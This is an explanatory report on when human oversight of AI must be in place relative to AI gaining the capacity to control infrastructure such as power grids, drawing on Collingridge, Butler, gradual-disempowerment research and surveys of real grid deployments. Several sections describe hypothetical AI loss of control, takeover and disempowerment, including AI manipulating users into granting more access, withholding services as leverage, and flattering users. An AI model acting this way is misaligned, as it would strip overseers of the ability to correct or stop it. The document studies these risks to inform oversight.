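# When human oversight of advanced AI must be in place: before, during or after AI gains the capacity to control infrastructure

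## What oversight, control and dependence mean, and why their order matters

Human oversight of AI means, roughly, that people can notice when an AI system is going wrong and act in time. How early this oversight must be working is a separate question from what it should consist of. Timing matters most where AI systems help run critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure endangers a society, such as electricity, water, transport, finance and communications.

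A hypothetical power grid shows why the order matters. The company that runs the grid installs an AI system to forecast demand and recommend which power stations should run. Engineers in the control room check the recommendations against their own. After a few years the recommendations are good, the engineers mostly accept them, and the company lets the system send instructions to some stations directly. Later the company stops training new engineers to balance the grid by hand, since nobody does that any more. At some point in this process, the system becomes able to black out a region. At some point, switching it off would itself cause serious shortages. The company may also eventually make it possible for a particular person in the control room to stop the system and run the grid without it. Whether anyone usefully oversees the grid depends on the order of these three changes, and nothing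 in the process guarantees a good order.

### Oversight as four abilities

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on who has the authority to halt a powerful AI system, offers a usable definition of oversight. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, while doing so can still change the outcome. The paper calls this "control", but this report calls it "oversight" because "control" needs a broader meaning here.

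On the grid, people can detect a problem reliably only if some readings bypass the AI system. A challenge counts only if it comes before the decision, from someone whose pay does not depend on the decision going through. Stopping an action requires a working mechanism and a person with the authority to use it. Reversing an action requires at least a manual fallback, meaning that people have shown in tests that they can run the service without its automated layer.

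Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the technical side of stopping an AI system from the institutional side. An off switch is of little use unless it works and someone on shift is allowed to press it. Their paper deals with permission and assumes the switch works, which is a large assumption. They also treat the ability to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. This standard is demanding, and three of the four disclose that they build tools for reviewing decisions, but it seems right for infrastructure, where an untested emergency procedure may fail when it is needed.

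Some effects cannot be reversed, such as the death of a patient during a blackout, even if engineers later restore power. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that when a decision could have irreversible effects, people must be able to prevent or constrain the action beforehand. People then have to rely on stopping the action instead of reversing it, so the ability to stop it has to exist before the action is taken.

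*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines the terms differently. It reserves "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, and uses "oversight" for governance, review after the event, and the monitoring that tells people when to step in. Under these definitions, an engineer who monitors the grid system is exercising oversight, and when she orders it to halt she is exercising control. The distinction is useful to auditors, since a company may have one and advertise the other. It matters less for the question of timing, because Manheim and Homewood also hold that oversight can prevent harm only when it is backed by some form of control. A supervisory body that can watch and object but cannot halt anything therefore does not count as oversight established in time, however early it began work.

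Manheim and Homewood also point out that some systems run too fast for a person to intervene, however many staff are on hand. Their example is a car's fuel injection, which operates within limits that engineers set in advance. This works because the engineers can describe every situation the device will meet. Manheim and Homewood argue that designers cannot build such limits reliably if the context changes or if nobody has bounded what the system may do. Much of the work of overseeing an AI system that acts on infrastructure at machine speed must therefore be done before anyone switches it on.

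### Control, capacity and dependence

Control is broader than supervising a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens anyway, or controls an honest lottery by buying a ticket, since winning once is luck.

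They list four requirements, and the grid company needs all of them:

- It must be able to set goals and revise them, for instance by deciding to hold more generating capacity in reserve after a bad winter.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Meters, a decision about which station to start, and a command that reaches the station make up one turn of that loop.
- It needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses, at sufficient strength and speed, to meet whatever disturbs the system. A company with one spare power station and two failures does not have it.
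- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. An AI system that minimises fuel cost so hard that it strips out the reserve is working against the company that installed it.

Control in this sense always belongs to someone, at a particular level, and comes in degrees. For example, the company may control the grid even though the engineer on shift has lost control of her part of it. Chin and colleagues also allow that an AI system can itself be in control if it shows enough goal-directed behaviour, even if it is not conscious.

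Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it, so talk of controlling politics or public debate is a fantasy. The reply is that "perturbing" a system so that it reliably moves where one wants is already most of what control means, and that without the word nobody could tell a government that can steer its economy from one that can't. That seems right, but such a broad definition counts both a blackout and an airline's chatbot that grants discounts against company policy (one of the paper's own examples) as a loss of control. To judge how urgent a loss of control is, one therefore also needs to know whose control was lost, over what, and how much of it.

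Arguments about AI and infrastructure often run together three things that this vocabulary can keep apart.

*Capacity for control* is the effect an AI system could have on infrastructure if it acted, whether or not it ever does. The idea is close to the "state of vulnerability" described in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A society is in that state once advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning the system pursues aims its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues conclude that solving alignment would not make the state safe, since nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance.

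On this account, an AI system's capacity to control infrastructure comes from both the model's ability and what people connect it to, including where they deploy it, which tools they give it and what they permit it to do with them. In the grid example, the system gained this capacity on the day the company let it send instructions to power stations, though no new model came out that day.

*Control actually exercised* means setting goals and achieving them. An AI system that could black out a region but keeps balancing supply and demand as the company wants is not exercising control over the company.

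*Dependence* means relying on a system that can't be stopped without serious loss, because no alternative is ready. It is measured by how much money, service or safety people lose when they switch the system off or replace it.

Each can occur without the others. The grid system has capacity but nobody depends on it during its first month with direct access to the stations, while engineers still do the same work in parallel. A forecasting program that cannot send commands has very little direct capacity, yet the company may be unable to plan the next day without it. A harmful outage is evidence of dependence, while a security test in which the system manages to disconnect a substation is evidence of capacity. Neither is evidence that the AI system has goals of its own. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if a court receives so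 much AI-generated fake evidence that the judges can no longer do their work reliably, they have lost control even though no machine has replaced them.

The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer regain control without intolerable losses. Official definitions of AI loss of control differ on whether it must reach this point. Stix and colleagues compare several and find that the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. Treating the point of no return as a separate event avoids having to choose between these definitions, since people may lose control and regain it days later. Under this definition, a society could also pass the point with a perfectly obedient machine if it depended on the machine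 so heavily that giving it up would cause intolerable losses.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The difficulty of choosing when to control a technology is older than modern AI. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and his argument is still the usual starting point. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology, but these two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

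Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 designers and legislators could have altered it easily, but none of them could have foreseen air pollution on the scale of a modern city. By the time everyone could see the pollution, entrenchment had made the car very hard to alter. A technology becomes entrenched when other technologies grow up around it, so changing it means changing them too.

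Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. According to Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, his remedy was to make decisions that people can correct. A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage at little expense. In practice this favours low fixed costs, several technical options kept available at once, and many small units rather than a few large ones. Collingridge admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive. On the grid, it would mean paying engineers every year to stay good at a job the AI system does better.

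Genus and Stirling draw attention to the "hedging circle" that Collingridge's book describes in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage, so they assume generous growth in demand and build supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as the planners assumed. A company that expects AI to run its grid could create a similar circle. It might stop training people to operate the grid manually because it expects not to need them, and without trained operators, it would then have to rely on AI.

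Croy points out that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor or correct it either. So the advice to pay for correctability doesn't tell anyone how much to spend at the stage when it is supposed to help. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and then the money would have been wasted. Croy answers that ignorance is rarely total. Predictions improve gradually, and while they are still poor, it makes sense to keep some correctable options among those under development, without requiring every option to be correctable.

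*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests a way to approach the question of how much people know in advance about AI in infrastructure. It examines four decades of regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Risk management went comparatively well where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with pollutants whose chemistry was already understood. It also went well in complex systems whose builders had built precautions into the equipment and working routines, such as nuclear power, civil aviation and large electrical grids. It went badly with diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities.

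An AI system on a power grid appears to fall on both sides of that line. A blackout is a familiar harm whatever causes it, and grid engineers have long planned for failures. But the way an AI system might cause one is unfamiliar, because general-purpose AI is an extremely diffuse and weakly defined capability. Planners can therefore say a good deal in advance about what they need to protect and restore, but much less about how an AI system might endanger it. They still know more than Collingridge's account of the early stage allows, which weakens the excuse for waiting.

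### The timing condition

Four quantities turn the grid story into something one can check against real cases:

- *s*, the date on which people decide to set up oversight;
- *L*, the lead time, which runs from that decision until the oversight works in practice;
- *c*, the date on which the AI system acquires the capacity for control;
- *w*, the date on which the withdrawal cost becomes unbearable.

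Oversight is in time only if

*s + L < min(c, w)*

or, in words, only if the start date plus the lead time falls before both the arrival of the capacity and the point at which people can no longer afford to withdraw the system. None of the authors above proposes this formula. It is this reference's own bookkeeping, a way to line up dates from very different cases, and it can be no more exact than the dates that go into it.

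As an invented example, suppose the grid system will gain the capacity to black out a region in January 2030 (*c*), the company will be unable to do without the system from January 2033 (*w*), and working oversight takes three years to build. To have oversight in place before *c*, the company has to start before January 2027. If it starts in January 2028, oversight works from January 2031. The region is exposed for a year, but the engineers can still take the system out afterwards. If the company starts in January 2031, oversight arrives in January 2034, after *w*. Taking the system out would then do damage that nobody is willing to accept, so people may have passed the point of no return.

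All four quantities change. A manual fallback makes *w* later, which is what Collingridge's correctable decisions amount to in these terms. Withholding permissions makes *c* later, though perhaps not forever, because Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. The lead time probably grows with delay, because each year without manual operation leaves more skill to rebuild. Outsiders also know least about the lead time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish how long they take to build each system and how long independent teams take to check it, which would supply one part of it.

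The weakest term is "unbearable". The operator of a grid, a hospital on that grid and a finance ministry would each put *w* on a different date, so anyone who claims that the date has passed should specify for whom the consequences would be unbearable. *c* often becomes clear only in hindsight. The condition works fairly well for judging past cases, but anyone who uses it to plan ahead has to estimate both dates and leave a margin.

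### Four answers

People who disagree about when oversight must be in place mostly give one of four answers.

Putting oversight in place before the capacity exists is the only answer that aims to meet the timing condition from the outset. It faces the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, since people who build oversight early may build it against the wrong danger, and Croy's question of how much to spend has no good answer yet. The case for it is strongest where the harm is familiar and irreversible.

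*At a measured threshold.* Developers or governments test AI systems, and specified safeguards become compulsory once a system reaches a specified level of ability. This avoids the expense of guarding against systems that cannot yet do much, and uses knowledge as it comes in, much as Croy recommends. It works only if the tests catch the ability when it appears and the interval between the threshold and the dangerous capacity is longer than the lead time, and someone has to establish that both conditions hold.

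Oversight can come after evidence of harm, which is how industrial countries dealt with much pollution. They put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the result as a qualified success, because it depended on nature not collapsing suddenly in the meantime. Applying this approach to AI means accepting that oversight will miss *c*. It works only if society can absorb the first accident and *w* is still some way off.

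*It is already too late.* In one version of this answer, dependence on computers and AI has gone so far that *w* is in the past. In a stronger version, depending on a machine already means being under its control, so there was never a separate capacity to wait for. If either version is correct, the other three answers are plans for a date that has passed, so this one needs testing first.

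## The argument that depending on machines is already being controlled by them

The claim that people are already under the control of the machines they depend on is much older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to engines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

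1. Machines evolve. All of them descend from the lever, and people do for them what natural selection does for animals, by building more of the useful ones and letting the rest die out.
2. They evolve much faster than animals, and people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect is for people.
3. Machines will therefore overtake people eventually, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people now.
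4. The process has begun, because more people every day spend their working lives tending machines.
5. The remedy is to destroy every machine at once.
6. If someone objects that this is impossible, the objection itself proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Step 6 leaves the reader to either destroy every machine or concede that people already serve them. This relies on the unstated premise that people are the servants of whatever they cannot give up. Butler's own letter contains a counterexample. He says the machines will treat people kindly because they will need people just as people need farm animals, and he asks readers to imagine the fearful loss of human life that would follow if every animal in Great Britain died at once. Butler still counted people as the masters of the animals they depended on for their lives, so dependence alone does not prove servitude.

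The demand in step 5 is also too coarse to separate giving up all machines from giving up any one of them. People have since scrapped nearly every machine that Butler could have seen, including the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship whose engines he admired. They could do this because they had other machines to replace them. They still could not have lived without machines altogether, but the ability to get rid of any particular machine is what matters most for overseeing a particular AI system.

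It isn't clear how seriously Butler meant any of this. He developed the idea into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon*, but he told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter only showed how someone could defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. People who now say that society relies too heavily on AI to switch it off, and has therefore lost control, are making the inference in step 6 in earnest.

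### Drifting into dependence

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer.

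Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. In his first scenario, people accept the machines' decisions because those decisions bring better results than human ones. Nobody hands over power on purpose, and the machines do not seize it. Meanwhile society becomes more complicated, until the decisions that keep it running are too difficult for anyone to make without machines. By then people can't turn the machines off, because they would die without them.

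This passage explains how the alternatives disappear, which Butler never does. People stop practising a skill, the problem becomes too complex for the skills they remember, and eventually nobody could take over even if everyone wanted to. The same process has begun at the imaginary grid company that stops training engineers to balance supply by hand.

Still, people can remain in control even when they have no practical choice but to accept a machine's output. A pilot who lands in thick fog has to trust her instruments, but she chose the airport. To show that the machines would be in control, Kaczynski would need to add that they choose where society is going, or that people no longer can. In his second scenario, a small elite controls the machines and everyone else counts for very little. Critics of the later versions of the argument keep coming back to this possibility.

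### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most developed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They worry mainly that institutions will stop needing people, whereas Butler and Kaczynski worried that people would need machines too much.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that people influence large institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. People also have implicit influence, because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. The researchers think this implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

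For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Someone who wants coffee can get it because she has money, and she has money mostly because somebody pays for her work. If AI does the work more cheaply, she loses her wages and most of her say in what the economy produces. This can start before AI is good enough to replace her, when firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. That makes the replacement more likely. Collingridge's "hedging circle" works in much the same way.

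States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that orders its police to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by sources such as oil. Because these governments need their citizens' taxes less, they can buy the loyalty of a few important groups and give less attention to everyone else. AI could give many governments a similar source of income, and a security force that never refuses an order.

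Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them. This has put a rough limit on how destructive an ideology can be. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it harmed or killed its human audience.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one sphere to speed up the loss in the others, rather than be corrected by them. Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now live on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. This gives the state leverage over them and removes the leverage they had as taxpayers. Meanwhile, the companies can use their profits to lobby the state and shape opinion about AI.

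This argument does not require an AI system that wants power, and it fits the claim of Chin and colleagues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They also describe Bales's (2024) distinction between three forms of disempowerment, in which AI systems might dominate people, deprive them of the power to get things they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Only the first form resembles the servitude Butler described.

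Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical examples, and presented a version of it at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The evidence is best for the early stages. Rentier states show that governments can become less responsive when they need their citizens less, but those states still employ human police, so they can't show what happens when governments no longer need even those. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests an intermediate stage. Before people have to compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects their human members' values poorly, people have already started to lose influence, even though a person still formally holds every job.

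Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about human oversight. A company that keeps strict oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on it may fall behind its rivals. The more burdensome a rule is, the more people gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect laws that require human oversight of critical decisions to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps useful ones. They do not set a deadline, but their argument implies that people should secure oversight while institutions still depend on them enough to have to listen.

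### Power as the other side's dependence

Sixty years before these debates, the American sociologist Richard Emerson worked out how dependence and power are related. In "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962), he defined the power of one actor, A, over another, B, as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He then set it equal to B's dependence on A:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

B depends more on A when B has more at stake in what A provides, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. A can have power over B without ever using it. B also has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. If they depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, however much each could harm the other.

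This argument differs from Butler's, although it seems at first to prove him right because it equates one party's dependence with the other's power. An example shows the difference.

Suppose a hospital pays £2 million a year for an AI system that reads scans and decides which patients need treatment first. (All the figures here are invented, and Emerson did not measure dependence in money.) Without the system, the hospital would lose £10 million a year through cancelled treatment and emergency staffing. If there is only one supplier, the hospital would pay up to £10 million a year rather than go without, so the supplier can push for extra concessions worth up to £8 million a year, such as higher fees or access to patient records.

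Now a second supplier offers an equally good system for the same fee, and switching to it would cost the hospital £1 million. If the first supplier demands more than about £1 million extra in the coming year, the hospital is better off switching. The first supplier's power over the hospital has therefore fallen by seven-eighths, even though the doctors rely on AI as much as before and just as many scans would go unread if all such systems failed.

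Knowing who has power over a hospital that depends on AI requires knowing which supplier it depends on. A second supplier reduces that power only if it is a real alternative. If both companies resell the same underlying model, the hospital still depends on that model's developer, which could cut off both.

The hospital has some power too. Losing its £2 million would threaten the survival of a supplier with no other customers, but would matter little to one that served five hundred hospitals. Emerson describes several ways a weaker party can improve its position, including developing alternatives and forming coalitions. The hospital could keep enough radiologists in practice to read urgent scans, or negotiate jointly with the other 499 hospitals.

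The formula assumes that A is an actor that wants something from B, can notice when B refuses, and can withhold the service in response. A program that reads every scan it receives does none of this, though its supplier can. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) similarly holds that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people are dealing with whoever controls it. Butler overlooked this distinction when he described men bound as slaves to tend machines. A mill hand in 1863 had good reason to fear that the mill owner would dismiss him, but no reason to fear this from the loom.

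Kulveit and colleagues' argument survives this test better than Butler's. In Emerson's terms, citizens have power over a state because the state depends on them for taxes and labour. AI gives the state another source of both, so the state's dependence on its citizens falls, and their power over it falls by the same amount. AI can therefore reduce citizens' power without being a party to this relationship or having any power itself.

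### A kind master

If an AI system did have aims and could withhold what people need, people might still be comfortable. Butler thought they would be, and perhaps better off than in their "wild state". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly said in 1970 that people might be lucky enough for computers to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster.

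Sparrow relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has revived. On this theory, I am unfree if someone else could interfere with my choices whenever they liked, even if they never do. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. Applying this to Minsky's remark, Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

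Sparrow argues that a friendly AI could not secure people's freedom merely by asking them what they want and then doing it. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. But the people who worry most about superintelligent AI believe that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. If they are right, people would depend on its remaining kind.

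The argument is strained when Sparrow applies it to an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He says people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He thinks only a design that made such a wish impossible would preserve freedom, and he doubts that anyone could impose one on a superintelligence. If someone did, it's hard to see why the AI's ability to act on a wish it could never have should make anyone unfree. Nobody can guarantee that present systems will never want to harm people, so this difficulty barely weakens the practical point.

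Butler's argument still fails, because domination requires a party that can choose whether to interfere. A river that might flood a village endangers the people who live there, but it does not dominate them. Sparrow also assumes a superintelligent AI, so his conclusion does not carry over directly to a program that reads scans. It does apply to the hospital's supplier, which dominates the hospital if it may cut off the service at will, even if it never raises its price. An enforceable contract reduces that domination without reducing the hospital's reliance on the system. Emerson's two variables, what B has at stake and what else B could use, do not include this legal protection.

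If Sparrow is right that people become unfree when AI gains power that nobody can check, then the harm starts at *c*, when the capacity arrives, and an AI that behaves well afterwards doesn't undo it. Oversight that begins after the first abuse comes too late by this standard. Sparrow goes further and thinks people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

### Electricity, chips and the way back

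People depend on electricity at least as much as on AI, yet electricity does not control them. This is enough to refute Butler's step 6, which equates dependence with control. Electricity has no aims, and the companies that sell it usually work under rules about prices and disconnection, so they can't easily use the dependence to make customers obey. But the comparison doesn't show that AI is equally safe to depend on, because an AI system might make decisions that electricity can't, such as which district should lose power first.

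Another objection is that AI also depends on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its data centres. Butler saw that machines needed people and thought this would keep the machines kind. He also saw that this dependence might end, since machines would need people for "even the continuance of their species" only until they could reproduce without help.

Mohseni puts this into a simple model, in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose that AI makes whatever people hold *s* times as productive. People then need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could achieve with no human help. Assume that the AI cares nothing for people, that they cannot threaten it, and that keeping human labour and institutions going takes no more than 1/*s*. Then trade can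 leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

*θ* < 1 − 1/*s*

If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them. The AI gains by handing over that quarter as long as it could produce less than three-quarters of its full output without people. Above that threshold, it does better by keeping everything and working without them.

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. A vastly more capable AI would still pay people if it needed them enough. Mohseni assumes that greater capability will bring greater independence, and says the need would end with AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The model does not predict either development. For now people build the chip factories and the power stations, so this objection has real force, but nobody knows how long it will hold.

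Mutual need also doesn't guarantee that people will be better off with AI than without it. Each party to a bargain will insist on at least what it would have if the talks broke down. If a breakdown meant a damaging conflict, people might reasonably accept terms that left them worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni points out that an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides even if one of them would prefer never to have met the other.

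The third objection is that people can take back what they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing authority to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Showing that a loss of power would be permanent requires separate evidence that authority moved, that human agency shrank as a result, and that every realistic way back closed. This seems right, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it is already too late. But a right to take over the controls is worth little if nobody has used it for ten years, so people who rely on this objection also need to show that humans could still use that right.

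### Criticism of the 2025 paper, and replies

Much of the criticism of Kulveit and colleagues accepts that many people could lose power but disputes who would end up with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum whose author calls them very rough, argues that wages may disappear but some people will still own companies and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. People with money will also still choose which films to watch and which ideas to pay for. The author asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing if they had truthful AI to warn them. The author expects power to become extremely concentrated among humans and considers this a serious danger. Extreme concentration and a catastrophe caused by misaligned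 AI each seem to the author about ten times more likely than a world in which AI does what people intend and every human still loses power.

Readers of the LessWrong post *Gradual Disempowerment* raised similar doubts. One observed that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing and still receive the profits, and asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AI systems in power rather than shareholders or dictators. A co-author agreed with much of this and conceded that the paper had not worked out how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden takeover. The co-author said gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it makes a takeover more likely, but could still imagine serious disempowerment without one. The co-author also expected the reader's assumption about AI rights to be the first to fail, which matters because an AI system that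 can own property could keep what it earns.

The notes then include an attempt to write the missing story. In it, about twenty leading developers compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their models. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them. Ideologies develop that excuse the waste, and the people in charge are too numerous and too hostile to one another to agree on a remedy. The author found this story more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. It is most plausible if the AI systems serve their users imperfectly.

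Whether power has passed to machines or to forty executives matters a good deal for oversight, because executives can be voted out, sued or arrested, at least for a while. The difference may matter little to somebody who has lost her job and her influence. The possibility of power passing to a few people also exposes a weakness in defining oversight as the ability of identifiable people to stop a system. A single owner with a working off switch would satisfy that definition, even though everyone else might still be powerless against the owner.

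Other critics think the problem would disappear if every AI system reliably did what its user wanted, because a worried user could ask where things were heading and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in the paper that every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion added that people often prefer not to hear bad news, and that an AI that respects this preference will not tell them any. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that welcomes the paper, is more hopeful. It compares the right kind of AI to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, and the wrong kind to being carried in a sedan chair. The commenter admits that designs for the first kind are still mostly conceptual.

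Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this type leave out most of society. He says they contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and nobody in them organises, protests or changes direction. He argues that technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to adopt it. He is right that the paper under discussion describes very little successful resistance, but it does give reasons to expect resistance to weaken: strikers lose their leverage when AI can do their jobs, and governments with better surveillance can break up protests earlier. Jedlička's criticism is stronger for the early stages, when strikers still have leverage and oversight would be easiest to establish.

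The notes also object that gradual disempowerment would be gradual, so people could wait, learn more, and then respond with the help of better AI. This argument for acting after evidence of harm has some merit when the harm is visible and people still have the means to correct it. But the paper predicts that both conditions will deteriorate. The usual statistics may show a fast-growing economy while people lose influence over it, along with the skills and bargaining power they need to respond. A single institution can already check whether skills are being lost. A hospital, for example, can count each year how many of its radiologists could work without AI.

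### When dependence would be control

Dependence on an AI system would amount to being controlled by it if three conditions held together.

*There is no workable alternative.* The people who rely on the system cannot replace it or do without it in the time available. A backup that takes six months to start does not help a hospital that needs power tonight. The best evidence of whether an alternative exists is a test in which people ran the service another way.

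*The system has discretion.* It chooses between outcomes that matter to people, and nobody has settled the choice in advance or can overrule it. A program that only forecasts electricity demand has very little discretion if engineers decide what to do with the forecast. It has more if they always follow the forecast without checking it, even if the forecast is still officially advice.

*Service can be made conditional.* Someone can supply or withhold the service depending on how the people who rely on it behave. The first two conditions are enough to give a system control over how a service runs. This one extends that control to the people who use the service, because it gives them a reason to obey. If the AI system can set the terms of supply in pursuit of its own aims, Butler's conclusion is true of that system. If only the supplier can set them, the supplier controls the people who use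 the service. If nobody can, people may still have lost control, as Chin and colleagues say, but no one has taken it from them.

Power grids are a good test of the first two conditions because the stakes are high and operators can say fairly precisely which decisions they have automated. Cases in which someone withdrew an AI system that people relied on test the first and third conditions, because they show who could end the service and what users could do about it.

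## Power grids: what AI runs and whether people can take over

Most AI systems in real electricity networks forecast, look for faults or give advice. The imaginary grid company gives its AI more control than most real companies do, by letting it send instructions to power stations.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and policy, asked utilities and system operators in 13 countries how they used AI. Its report *Energy and AI in East Asia* (2026) summarises the answers, which date from 2024. Almost 70% used AI to maintain equipment and plan operations, 54% used it to plan grid development, and only 23% used it in real-time operation. The IEA attributes the low real-time figure to concerns about reliability, since control-room operators, unlike planners, may not have time to catch a mistake.

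It isn't clear from the 23% how many operators let AI act. The IEA's examples of real-time use include estimating how stable the grid is and how much current a line can carry, and an AI system can do both without sending commands. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that more than two in five utilities use AI for tasks such as predictive maintenance and outage management. But IBM sells AI to utilities, and its categories don't separate advice from action either. There seems to be no reliable count of grid operators that let AI send commands without a person's approval.

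### Who takes the final action

In many named deployments, AI only supplies information. ERCOT manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools that the organisation uses. One forecasts the charge left in batteries and the demand from large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual movements in market prices. ERCOT thinks language models could support its staff but have limited reliability for critical applications.

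South Korea's state-owned grid company, KEPCO, has used AI since 2021 to analyse sensor readings from its substations. According to the IEA, the system detected 59 problems in its first two years, and early repairs in three serious cases saved about $22.5 million. Southern California Edison has a similar system that identifies faults with more than 80% accuracy. This is accurate enough to tell a crew where to look, but few engineers would let the system disconnect lines by itself.

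Other systems recommend what to do. The German engineering association VDE (2026) reports that GridCompanion, from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB-AST research institute, helps control-room staff analyse problems without intervening in the grid. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) describes AINETUS, a European system that shows operators its recommendations and lets them judge. The AI agent in a product described in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) goes a little further by deciding which analyses to run before it briefs the operators. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a California pilot in which a language model helps the grid operator check requests to take equipment out of service. A trade press article, Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*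 (July 2025), reported that the pilot was the first time a US grid operator had deployed AI for this kind of work.

Great Britain may eventually give AI more control of its grid. Its system operator, NESO, handles dispatch, which means deciding which power stations run and instructing them. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* presents a plan for "AI-powered dispatch" of renewable energy. For now, the listed outputs of the project NESO calls the "Grand Optimiser" are an architecture plan, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes the same programme more modestly, as support for control-room decisions.

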